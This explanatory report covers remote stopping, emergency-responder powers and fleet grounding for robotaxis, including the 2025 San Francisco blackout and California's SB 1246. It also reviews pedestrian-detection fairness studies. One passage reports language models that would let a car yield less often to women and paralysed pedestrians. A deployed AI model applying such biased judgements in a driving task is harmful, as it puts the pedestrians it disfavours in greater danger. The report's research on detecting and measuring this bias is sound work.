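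Other duties apply only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes remote staff. Passengers must then be able to call the staff by audio and video, and the staff must be able to see the cabin and the road on camera and open powered doors. For a passenger with chest pains, a call may be more useful than a stop, because the remote operator can change the destination to a hospital.

Some low-speed shuttles also have a hardware emergency stop, usually a red button like those on factory machines. It connects directly to the brakes or the power supply, so it works even if the driving software has crashed. In one common design, a steady current holds the brakes off, and pressing the button cuts the current so that the brakes clamp on. The drawback is that the button stops the shuttle wherever it is, even on a level crossing.

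### Cutting power and stopping under control

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting a machine's power immediately and using that power to slow the machine first. A factory robot bolted to the floor can often lose power safely, but a moving car needs power to steer, detect obstacles and brake smoothly.

A remote stop should tell the driving system to stop the vehicle and leave the power on until it is stationary. If somebody instead cuts power to the motor of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and air and tyre resistance slow it at 0.3 metres per second squared, the car will roll for about 320 metres. A controlled stop at 4 metres per second squared takes 24 metres. If the power cut also disables the sensors and steering, nothing guides the car while it rolls. Cutting the power makes sense once the vehicle has stopped, for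 instance before firefighters work near the battery.

A hard stop can injure passengers, even at low speed if they are not wearing seat belts. In February 2020, a passenger in Columbus, Ohio, fell from the seat and was hurt when an EasyMile shuttle made an emergency stop from about 7 miles per hour (11 km/h). NHTSA suspended passenger service on the company's 16 shuttles in ten states while it investigated. One case does not show how common such injuries are.

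In normal driving, the European Commission limits vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers to a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, which may change by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. From 25 km/h, and ignoring the time the brakes take to build up, a shuttle needs:

- 10 metres and 2.9 seconds at 2.4 metres per second squared
- 6 metres and 1.7 seconds at 4, the normal upper limit for a minimal risk manoeuvre
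- 3 metres and 0.9 seconds at 8, a hard emergency stop

The hardest stop is seven metres shorter than the gentlest, which could save a child who has run in front of the shuttle. But a passenger who presses the button because of a missed stop gains nothing from the shorter distance, and hard braking could make people standing in the aisle fall. The regulation allows harder braking in emergencies, so a manufacturer has to decide whether every press of the button counts as an emergency. Two separate controls would be better, with an ordinary button for asking to get off and a covered one for danger.

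### Remote termination, assistance and driving

Remote termination lets company staff end a trip from afar. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, remote assistants can do this by alerting the driving system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle still chooses where to stop and controls its own brakes. The command is quick to send, but someone first has to notice the problem.

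UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, defines remote termination but not remote assistance. It refers to remote functions 19 times, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The drafting group could not agree on definitions of the other kinds of remote support for the first version, and there is a proposal to add them in a second. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, under proposed guidance, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing. Both terms cover cases in which the system needs help with a tactical decision, such as whether to pass an obstacle, but continues to perform the whole driving task.

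The lack of a shared definition matters because staff will probably use assistance far more often than termination. Two manufacturers could give the same job different names in their safety cases, and an inspector would have to work out whether the staff are advising the vehicle or driving it.

The European Commission's regulation allows a "remote intervention operator" to request a stop, switch the driving system on or off, confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle has proposed, change the route or the stopping points, and help passengers, but never to drive. The vehicle must record each request it sends and each input it receives, so investigators can find out whether a person approved a manoeuvre that went wrong. France's 2022 decree also requires a separate supervisor who checks that the operator follows the procedures, as the transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2024) explains.

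Remote driving depends much more on the quality of the link than remote assistance does. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, so the remote driver is always steering by an outdated image. A remote assistant can tolerate the same delay because the vehicle is still monitoring the road itself. California requires a company's safety case to state the average and maximum delays between its vehicles and its remote assistants.

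Fatigue could also affect remote drivers. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, while remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit. Taxi drivers who sit in the car are limited to 12 hours in any 24. The physical strain of driving remotely may differ, but fatigue still impairs a driver's ability to judge gaps in traffic.

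Remote functions stop working when a vehicle loses its communications link, so the manufacturer has to choose what the vehicle does then. If vehicles stop whenever they lose the link, a mobile network failure could leave hundreds of them standing in the road, but if they keep driving, nobody can stop them remotely. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a redundant communications network and constant monitoring of the link. It also asks companies to describe what happens when the link degrades, but does not prescribe what the vehicle should do. A sensible compromise would be to ignore short interruptions and, after a longer one, let the vehicle finish its trip or drive to a parking place if its own systems are working properly.

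### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the vehicles sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, according to a Waymo blog post quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and vehicles waited in the road for answers.

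The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but if the Assembly's figure is a count of stops, it could include the same vehicle several times. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders handled at least two of these. At least three robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

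The city could not get the vehicles moved quickly either. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its robotaxis off the streets, and Waymo suspended the service. According to Fortune (2025), Waymo said most passengers completed their trips before the vehicles returned to depots or pulled over.

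Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is largely right, since most of the vehicles' requests were probably reasonable. The software still contributed, because its designers had made the response to a citywide event depend on hundreds of separate human answers. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and Stanford CIS points out that staff may need to free particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system handles each vehicle separately.

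Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. It said it had adjusted the driving system, further trained its emergency hotline staff and started ranking problems by urgency. The Assembly committee adds that the vehicles have received an update to help them understand signals during a blackout. Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had for each vehicle, how long the disabled vehicles had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity. *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who sees the outage as evidence that regulators need to control how companies use remote operation.

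### How a queue of requests forms

In an invented example, a company has 800 robotaxis and 40 remote assistants, each of whom needs 30 seconds per request. Together, the assistants can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day, each vehicle drives for 20 minutes between requests, so the fleet sends about 39 requests a minute and hardly any vehicles have to wait.

In a blackout, the vehicles need help more often. Once every assistant is busy, they still answer only 80 requests a minute, so each of the 800 vehicles gets an answer once every 10 minutes on average. If a vehicle drives for 5 of those minutes and gets help for half a minute, it spends the other 4.5 waiting. The general formula is:

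average wait = (vehicles × time per request ÷ assistants) − driving time between requests − time per request

A result below zero means the assistants have spare capacity, though a few vehicles may still wait briefly when requests arrive at the same time.

| Driving time between requests | Time per request | Average wait | Vehicles waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 seconds | Close to zero | Hardly any |
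| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 360 |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 33 minutes | 660 |

The wait can grow if each request becomes harder to answer, perhaps because the assistant has to look for a way round other stalled robotaxis. In the last row, requests are no more frequent than in the second row, but the wait is seven times as long.

Hiring more assistants would help. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), early versions of this bill on remote operations required one remote assistant or driver for every three vehicles, and amendments in May 2026 changed that to one for every five. In the example, one for every five would mean 160 assistants, enough to prevent a lasting queue in the first three rows but not in the fourth, which needs one for every 3.5 vehicles. On a normal day, about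 140 of the 160 would have nothing to do.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* opposes a fixed ratio and suggests measuring requests per hour, trip or mile instead. The example supports this up to a point, because the number of requests matters as much as the number of staff. But a company could have a good annual average and still fail on a day when every vehicle requests help at once. A regulator should therefore ask how many requests a company could get in its worst credible hour and test whether it can handle them. Software that safely lets vehicles cross most dark junctions without requesting help would remove the queue in the example with no extra staff.

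Emergency calls should have a separate line. If the city's 31 calls had arrived at random over six hours and taken ten minutes each, about 1 caller in 16 would have had to wait with three people assigned only to that line, and about 1 in 80 with four. A 53-minute hold is therefore hard to excuse by the size of the blackout, even if the real calls came in clusters.

### What emergency officials can order

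California had already passed a law on such calls, but its main requirements did not apply until 1 July 2026, six months after the blackout. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) requires companies that run vehicles without a person on board to have a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. A remote human operator who knows the status of the vehicles must answer within 30 seconds. Most of the vehicles, though not heavy lorries, must also have a two-way voice device that lets an official standing beside one reach an operator within 30 seconds.

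The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the vehicle has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to the override, and the company must train them to use it.

An official can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that vehicles must leave or avoid. The area can be just a street address or an intersection, and the message must include the initial duration of the restriction. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message, but this limit does not include the time a vehicle needs to leave. At 30 km/h a robotaxi can travel a kilometre in two minutes, so firefighters will still need to close the road, because a vehicle three streets away could drive into a fire scene before the direction reaches it.

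A company must certify that it complies with the law before the state will renew its permit or let it expand to new conditions. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, warns that federal law may override some of the state's design requirements, such as the voice device, because NHTSA regulates how manufacturers build vehicles. The phone line requirement seems less vulnerable because it concerns how the company operates.

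Answering the phone does not move a broken vehicle. The law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene, as Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, argued on behalf of California's cities. SB 1246, signed on 30 September 2026, fills this gap, but only from 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reprints the final text, which contains no staffing ratio. Its main requirements are:

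- The company must immediately send a technician when a vehicle is blocking traffic or an emergency official asks for one, and the technician must be able to move or tow it.
- The company must have enough staff and network capacity to respond immediately to every request for remote help.
- If a shared failure immobilises much of the fleet, the company must tell local authorities where the vehicles are and what state they are in.
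- For a commercial vehicle without manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral so that officials can move it, make it move as they direct, or turn it off and keep it stationary until an official says otherwise.

Under the European Commission's 2022 text, a vehicle may leave its stopped state once its self-checks confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. This matters to a firefighter working in front of a robotaxi, because a self-check may find that the brakes are working without detecting the firefighter's hose under the wheels.

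SB 1246 excuses a company from responding immediately if a wider telecommunications failure outside its direct control has cut off its vehicles. This exception is fair to the company, but a severe earthquake would probably trigger it when the city most needed clear roads. The technicians are the better protection in that case because they can drive or walk to a vehicle that no longer responds.

Cities will be able to sue for up to $5,000 for each breach of the duties on technicians and fleet failures, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. If the three robotaxis known to have hindered emergency services in the blackout had met that condition, the obstruction penalties would have totaled at most $30,000, which a large company could easily absorb. Publishing each company's response times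 every quarter may put more pressure on companies, because officials could use the figures when deciding on permits.

In its stated reasons for the law, the legislature says that everyone who gives vehicles remote input needs to be in the United States so that messages arrive quickly. But the binding rule covers only remote drivers, who must be in the country and hold a licence valid in California. Remote assistants also need a driving licence under existing state rules, but the state accepts a foreign one, so they may work abroad. The distinction makes sense for delay, which matters less when the vehicle is driving itself. An overseas assistant's understanding of San Francisco streets depends on training, which the location rule does not address.

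Texas relies more on planning than on deadlines. Its 2025 law on commercial driverless vehicles requires companies to give the state a plan that explains how first responders can contact a fleet specialist, tell whether a vehicle is driving itself and get it off the road. The state can suspend a company's authorisation if its vehicles endanger the public.

There is no binding federal equivalent. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. It cited vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. It told developers to prioritize fixing this and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that do not address significant safety concerns. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) quotes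 the letter and describes a bill in Congress that would require a national hotline standard and a final NHTSA rule within two years. It says this Congress is unlikely to act on the bill. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is also taking comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on emergency responders.

### Grounding a fleet

A company can ground its fleet by refusing new trips and sending the vehicles back to their depots. It should rarely stop them all where they are. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis drives 150,000 miles a day, spread evenly, and engineers discover a flaw that causes a serious collision once every 10 million miles, the more pessimistic end of Cruise's estimate for the flaw in its software. Letting the vehicles finish their trips over two hours adds at most 12,500 miles and a 1 in 800 chance of a serious collision. Stopping all 1,000 at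 once would be safer only if each sudden stop had less than a 1 in 800,000 chance of causing an equally serious crash. An immediate stop would be right if the flaw made the brakes fail several times a day, or if somebody else had gained control of the vehicles.

Regulators act through the company's operating permit. When Cruise robotaxis repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency crews in August 2023, California could only suspend or revoke the permit or leave it alone, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Since April 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles has been able to order such a cut, restrict the area, roads, weather or hours of operation, or require a person on board. This is a clear improvement, because a regulator whose only penalties are drastic may wait too long to use them.

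For many violations, the department must give 30 days' notice. It can act immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information or if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the department can finish investigating. The company can ask for a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime.

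These rules also apply to privately owned cars. If the state suspends a manufacturer's permit, the manufacturer must tell the owners, and the affected driving feature may not operate on public streets. The manufacturer must also keep the driving system off public roads until the owner's car has the latest required updates. An owner who can still drive the car manually loses a convenience, but someone who bought a car without a steering wheel because of a disability could lose all use of it. A regulator should therefore consider restricting speed or area before imposing a full suspension.

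### Misuse, state power and cyberattack

Any means of stopping a vehicle can be misused. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which took no technical skill. A passenger might press the stop button as a joke, or a stranger might try to stop a car to threaten the person inside. The passenger's button should still work without anyone's approval, because a delay could hurt someone who needs it. When someone outside causes the stop, the passenger's best protection is a quick connection to remote staff who can see what is happening and call the police.

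Official powers need firmer limits. California's law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event requiring immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. That covers a burning building, but an official could also apply it to a protest that is damaging shop windows. Keeping robotaxis out of the area would then make it harder for people who do not drive to leave. The list of officials who may send messages closing an area to robotaxis is open-ended. From 2028, traffic and parking enforcement staff will count as emergency officials for some purposes, including directing a vehicle without manual controls.

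The law does not address what happens to a passenger when an official orders their vehicle to move. When police signal an ordinary car to stop, the driver stays at the wheel and makes the stop, but a robotaxi could take its passenger somewhere they did not choose. Moving the vehicle 50 metres out of an ambulance's way burdens the passenger little, but taking them to a police station amounts to detention, and the usual rules on detention should apply. The law could limit such orders to clearing a hazard and require the company to tell the passenger who gave the order and why.

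SB 1246 will require companies to record their responses to emergency officials' requests and report them quarterly. The published summaries will be grouped by company because the aim is to check whether companies obey. The public would also need figures for each agency, including the reason for each order and how long it lasted, to see whether officials misuse the power.

Cyberattacks are a concern because one command can reach many vehicles. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against intrusions and false control commands. The European Commission requires protection from unauthorised access under UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. A certificate shows that a company followed a recognised process, but it cannot rule out undiscovered weaknesses. The phone line creates a more ordinary risk, because a caller could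 pose as a police officer and staff have little time to check. Companies and agencies can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how officials will identify themselves. The law already gives companies 30 business days to set up geofencing with an agency that asks for it.

Designers can also limit the harm from a false command. If a remote stop can only request a safe stop, an intruder who misuses it cannot steer the vehicle into anyone. Remote driving gives an intruder more to exploit, so companies that don't need it have a good reason to leave it out. A false stop sent to a whole fleet could still deliberately cause the kind of disruption seen in the San Francisco blackout. Requiring a second person to approve any command to a large group would make this harder and add little risk. In the 1,000-robotaxi example, waiting two minutes for that approval adds about 210 miles of driving and a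 1 in 48,000 chance of a serious collision.

The case for a remote stop remains strong. Without one, a firefighter facing an empty robotaxi would have to wait for a tow truck, and a company that discovered a dangerous fault could not act quickly. Stopping a single vehicle should be easy, because a mistake usually delays one passenger by a few minutes. Commands to a whole fleet, and commands that move an occupied vehicle, should require stricter checks because they can do much more harm.

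## Measuring whether a vehicle protects people equally

Passengers, remote staff and emergency officials may each have a way to stop an automated vehicle. A pedestrian crossing in front of it usually has none and depends on the vehicle to detect them. If it detects some groups less reliably than others, it exposes those groups to more danger, even if nobody intended that. Researchers can measure this injustice, but a vehicle may look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

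### Equal detection, equal injury risk and equal access

A pedestrian detector is software that draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image and gives the box a confidence score. Researchers compare its boxes with ones that people have drawn by hand. They usually count a person as found if the overlap covers at least half of the two boxes' combined area. The miss rate follows from these counts:

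miss rate = people missed ÷ (people missed + people found)

If a detector misses 30 of 100 children and 10 of 100 adults, its miss rate for children is three times its miss rate for adults, a gap of 20 percentage points.

A pedestrian detector's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the minimum confidence score at which the software accepts a detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from European streets. YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of people when every detection counted, and 51.3% when only those scoring at least 0.75 did. The gap in miss rates between people standing with their legs together and people in mid-stride also grew, from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points. A car can't simply accept every detection, because it would brake for pedestrians who aren't there. But a manufacturer could choose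 a threshold that makes its published gap look small, unless a regulator required it to report the gap at the threshold its vehicles use.

Equal miss rates are also different from equal injury risk. Suppose a car detects adults at 40 metres but children only at 25, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h it stops within about 18 metres, so it avoids both. From 70 km/h it needs about 33 metres, so it avoids the adult but hits the child at about 38 km/h. The difference in detection causes no injuries at the lower speed but could kill a child at the higher one. A company could equalise the outcome without changing the detector by keeping the car below about 60 km/h wherever children might be.

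A vehicle that detects everyone equally well can still injure some people more seriously than others, since a blow that bruises a 30-year-old may break an 80-year-old's hip. Injury rates also depend on what the injuries are divided by. If wheelchair users avoid a dangerous junction, their injuries per head will look low, even though their injuries per crossing may be very high.

Equal access is a separate requirement from equal protection. A robotaxi service could protect everyone on the street equally and still leave a wheelchair user at the kerb because none of its vehicles has a ramp.

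### Age, skin tone and darkness

The evidence about children is the most consistent. Brandão found in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) that all 24 top methods on a standard benchmark missed children more often than adults. The difference in miss rates between men and women was not statistically significant.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in street images from New York and the San Francisco area. It scored them on average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false boxes. When a box had to match the person's position closely, eight detectors averaged 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. With the usual looser match, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors were therefore finding both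 groups about equally well but placing the boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people. An inexact box can mislead a car about where somebody is, but that is less serious than missing the person. The test images included only 100 people with darker skin, and the paper's margin of error for that group was wider than the gap.

One remedy, tripling the weight of darker-skinned people in one detector's training, raised its strict score from 53.5 to 58.3 for that group and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only slightly, but neither group lost accuracy.

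In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test, with eight detectors and 8,311 images from four collections. Two people independently labelled the age group and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and a third settled disagreements. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points. The abstract gives this difference as "20.14%", but in relative terms the rate for children was about 85% higher.

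The table shows four of the detectors, from a run in which Li and colleagues used a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 1.4 |

CSP looks fairest by both the gap and the ratio between miss rates for children and adults, yet it misses almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. Its miss rates are closer to equal mainly because it is bad at detecting adults. A regulator who limited only the gap would push manufacturers towards the more dangerous detector, so a sensible rule would also cap the miss rate for whichever group is missed most often.

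Size explains part of the gap. Children take up less of an image, and the people whom all the detectors missed also tended to appear small. This doesn't excuse the gap, since a car has to avoid small people too.

The study's finding on skin tone changed between versions. The first version, in 2023, reported that the eight detectors missed darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people, by 7.52 percentage points on average. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), publicized the figure. Nearly all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points. The other six averaged about a quarter of a point. In the later tables, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss fewer than 6% of darker-skinned people at every level of image contrast, and the average gap across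 all eight detectors is 0.44 points, with lighter-skinned people missed slightly more often. Both detectors originally had the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78%, which is odd for two different designs and may point to a fault in processing the results, though that is a guess.

The gap by age remained after the revision, so it became the main finding. The abstract of the journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), emphasises children and does not mention a gap by skin tone.

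Darkness made detection worse for everyone and widened some gaps. In the revised results, the gap between children and adults grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. Men and women had almost equal miss rates by day, but in the first version the detectors missed 40.05% of women and 36.55% of men at night. The average gap is the same without the two suspect detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, and the journal version still reports a significant difference at night. In the first version, the skin-tone gap also widened at night, but this came entirely from those two detectors, and the other six missed slightly fewer darker-skinned people than lighter-skinned ones.

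Reports of a gap in miss rates should include the rates themselves. In rain, the detectors' miss rate rose from 17.9% to 29.1% for adults and from 39.2% to 50.6% for children. The gap stayed at about 21 points, while the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The detectors therefore became fairer by the ratio, even though they missed a larger share of both groups.

### Separating the causes in a simulator

In street photographs, skin tone is hard to separate from clothing, lighting, distance and the other people in the scene. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tried to isolate its effect in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*. They tested DETR, a newer kind of detector, on a photo collection with 50,000 labelled people and then in a driving simulator.

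Across the whole collection of street photographs, the detector did better on people with lighter skin. But when Pathiraja and colleagues kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on people with darker skin by most measures. The mix of people in a picture evidently affects the result, so a single skin-tone gap measured in such photographs is hard to interpret.

The simulator experiment filled a town with one type of pedestrian at a time and varied the fog. The detector consistently did worse on small bodies, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The simulated people were almost fully clothed, and each skin tone had only one figure, so the experiment could have missed an effect that depends on bare arms or legs. The result for small bodies fits the findings of Brandão and of Li and colleagues, who used photographs.

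The disadvantage for small bodies disappeared close to the car, but a detector that finds children reliably only at short range still creates the problem in the braking example. Fog generally narrowed the gaps between groups while making detection worse, so here too a smaller gap did not mean that people were safer.

### Wheelchair users and other people the tests leave out

None of these teams measured a miss rate for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left disability out because it is hard to identify consistently in images from a vehicle, but a wheelchair, unlike deafness or autism, is usually visible. Researchers already classify wheelchairs by type from photographs for work on passenger boarding, as in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026). Moura (2022), in a policy brief on disability bias, had already warned that disabled people are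 missing from the data developers use to train and test automated vehicles.

Indirect evidence suggests that wheelchair users could be at a disadvantage. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how much the miss rate rises when something hides a particular joint. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a joint in the lower body added 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Their typical case is a person standing behind a parked car, but a wheelchair can also hide its user's legs, and it changes the outline that a detector was trained to recognize. Only a direct test could establish how much a wheelchair affects the miss rate.

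Posture affects detection even when people are fully visible. Detectors missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back, by 3.0 and 6.3 points. A person crossing the road ahead of a car is usually side-on to it. Detectors also missed people standing with their legs together, as many do while waiting to cross, more often than people in mid-stride. These gaps remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded everyone who appeared small in the image. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest gaps, so accuracy and fairness can improve together.

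### Detecting a person and giving way

A vehicle can detect everyone equally well and still yield to some people less often, as human drivers do. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites US research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for a driver to stop. Some developers want to use general-purpose language models to add common sense to driving decisions, but these models learn from text and images that people produced.

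Yoldas and colleagues gave four language models 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and asked whether the car should stop. They added one personal characteristic at a time and left everything else unchanged, so any change in the answer had to come from that characteristic. Qwen-3, a small open model, answered that the car should stop for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not mentioned but for only 61% of women. It gave that answer for 10% of people described as paralysed, while Llama-3.1 did so for 95% of them and for at least 99.6% of people in every other disability group. GPT-4o showed only small differences.

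The word "paralysed" may exaggerate the result. A model told that a paralysed pedestrian is about to cross might conclude that the person cannot move. That would be poor reasoning rather than prejudice, although the pedestrian would be in the same danger either way. A misreading of this kind does not explain the gap between women and pedestrians of unstated gender.

Models that judged images directly made worse driving decisions overall. In scenes where a model itself estimated that the pedestrian wanted to cross and needed the car to stop, the median stopping rate ranged from 1% to 30%, depending on the model. No company could put such a model in charge of a car, and all the models except GPT-4o were small enough to run inside a vehicle. The results are weak evidence about robotaxis on the road today, but a developer who does use a language model could run the same word-swapping test in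 an afternoon.

### Do real vehicles have the same gaps?

The main objection to the detection studies is that they tested research software on single photographs. A robotaxi observes a person many times a second, tracks them between images, and may combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A detector that misses a child in one image may find the same child a tenth of a second later.

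How much it helps to take several images depends on why the detector misses people. Suppose it misses 26% of children in each image, close to the rate for Faster R-CNN, and the car takes ten images a second. If misses were random from one image to the next, the detector would miss a given child in all ten images about once in 700,000 cases. If it always missed the same 26 children in 100, perhaps because they were small, in shadow and half hidden, the extra images would not help. The actual rate of missing a child in all ten images must lie between these extremes, but it cannot be determined from single-image miss rates.

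Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and skin tone should affect it much less than they affect a camera. But smaller people still reflect fewer laser beams. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, an adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide reflects about 28 of them at a distance of 50 metres, while a child 1.1 metres tall and 0.3 metres wide reflects about 11. At 25 metres the child reflects about 43, which is plenty, but by then a fast car may no longer be able to stop. Lidar should therefore reduce a detection gap by skin tone more than a gap by age. The detection studies all used ordinary camera images, so they did not test this.

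Adding sensors and tracking does not guarantee success either. Pathiraja and colleagues recall the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software classified the person as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time.

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, answered the objection in the King's College London press release. Zhang said that manufacturers don't disclose their detection software but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that they have the same problems. That is a good reason to ask manufacturers for data, but it doesn't establish that their vehicles have the same gaps. Even among the open detectors, the miss rate for children ranged from 26% to 61%, so knowing that a company started from one of them is little help in predicting how its finished vehicle performs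 after years of training on the company's own recordings.

Track tests of complete vehicles could settle much of the dispute. A tester could send adult, child and wheelchair-user dummies across the vehicle's path, by day and by night, and record how far away each one was when the vehicle began to track it steadily. The results would be in metres, which an engineer can convert into stopping distances. Manufacturers could make the same measurement on fleet recordings, labelled afterwards, which would include clothing and behaviour that no dummy reproduces. If the vehicle detected children at the same distance as adults, or with ample room to stop at the speeds it drives, the objection would be right about that vehicle. Injury figures would be the most direct evidence, but serious collisions are so rare that comparisons between small groups would not be informative for years.

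### Sharing risk between road users

Once a vehicle has detected everyone nearby, it still has to decide how much room to give each of them. Even half a metre can move risk from one person to another. Planning software can estimate this for each possible path:

expected harm to a person = probability of hitting them × severity of the injury if it happens

The planning algorithm then adds up the costs of each path and chooses the path with the lowest total. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2022) includes three ethical principles in that cost. The Bayes principle minimises the overall expected harm, and the paper reports that most road users prefer it. The equality principle penalises differences in expected harm between people. The maximin principle, which the paper traces to John Rawls's theory of justice, minimises the worst injury anyone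 could suffer, however unlikely it is.

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on its right while a motorcyclist approaches in the opposite lane. On a scale where death counts as 1, the harm from a collision would be 0.4 for the cyclist and 0.8 for the motorcyclist. The table gives invented figures for three lane positions, with expected harm per 10 million such manoeuvres. In the top row, for example, the car would hit 30 cyclists, so the expected harm to cyclists is 30 × 0.4 = 12.

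| Gap to the cyclist | Expected harm to the cyclist | Expected harm to the motorcyclist | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 12 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.5 metres | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 metres | 3 | 20 | 11.5 | 17 |

A car that follows only the Bayes principle passes 1 metre from the cyclist, because that position has the lowest average. The cyclist then bears six times as much expected harm as the motorcyclist. To include equality, a programmer could use this cost:

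cost = average expected harm + *w* × difference

The weight *w* expresses how much inequality matters. At 1 metre the cost is 7 + 10*w*, and at 1.5 metres it is 8. The car therefore moves half a metre to the left when *w* is greater than 0.1. The programmer cannot work out from sensor readings whether 0.05 or 0.2 is the right weight, yet the choice determines who is in more danger on every road where the car overtakes.

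The equality term has the same weakness as the gap between miss rates. A position that gave both people an expected harm of 20 would have a difference of zero, so a high enough *w* would make the car choose it over the 1-metre position, even though it is worse for both. A fixed ceiling avoids this. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend that no category of road user should face more risk than it does from conventional driving, which would set such a ceiling. If human drivers caused an expected harm of 9 to each person here, only the 1.5-metre position would comply.

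Maximin ranks the three positions equally, since the worst possible injury is 0.8 in each. It would favour slowing down, which makes any collision less severe. All three principles would probably favour waiting behind the cyclist until the motorcycle has passed, which might delay the passenger by five seconds. The conflict between the two riders arises only because the car overtakes sooner to save that time. The weight given to a passenger's time against other people's safety may therefore affect more riders than the choice between Bayes and equality.

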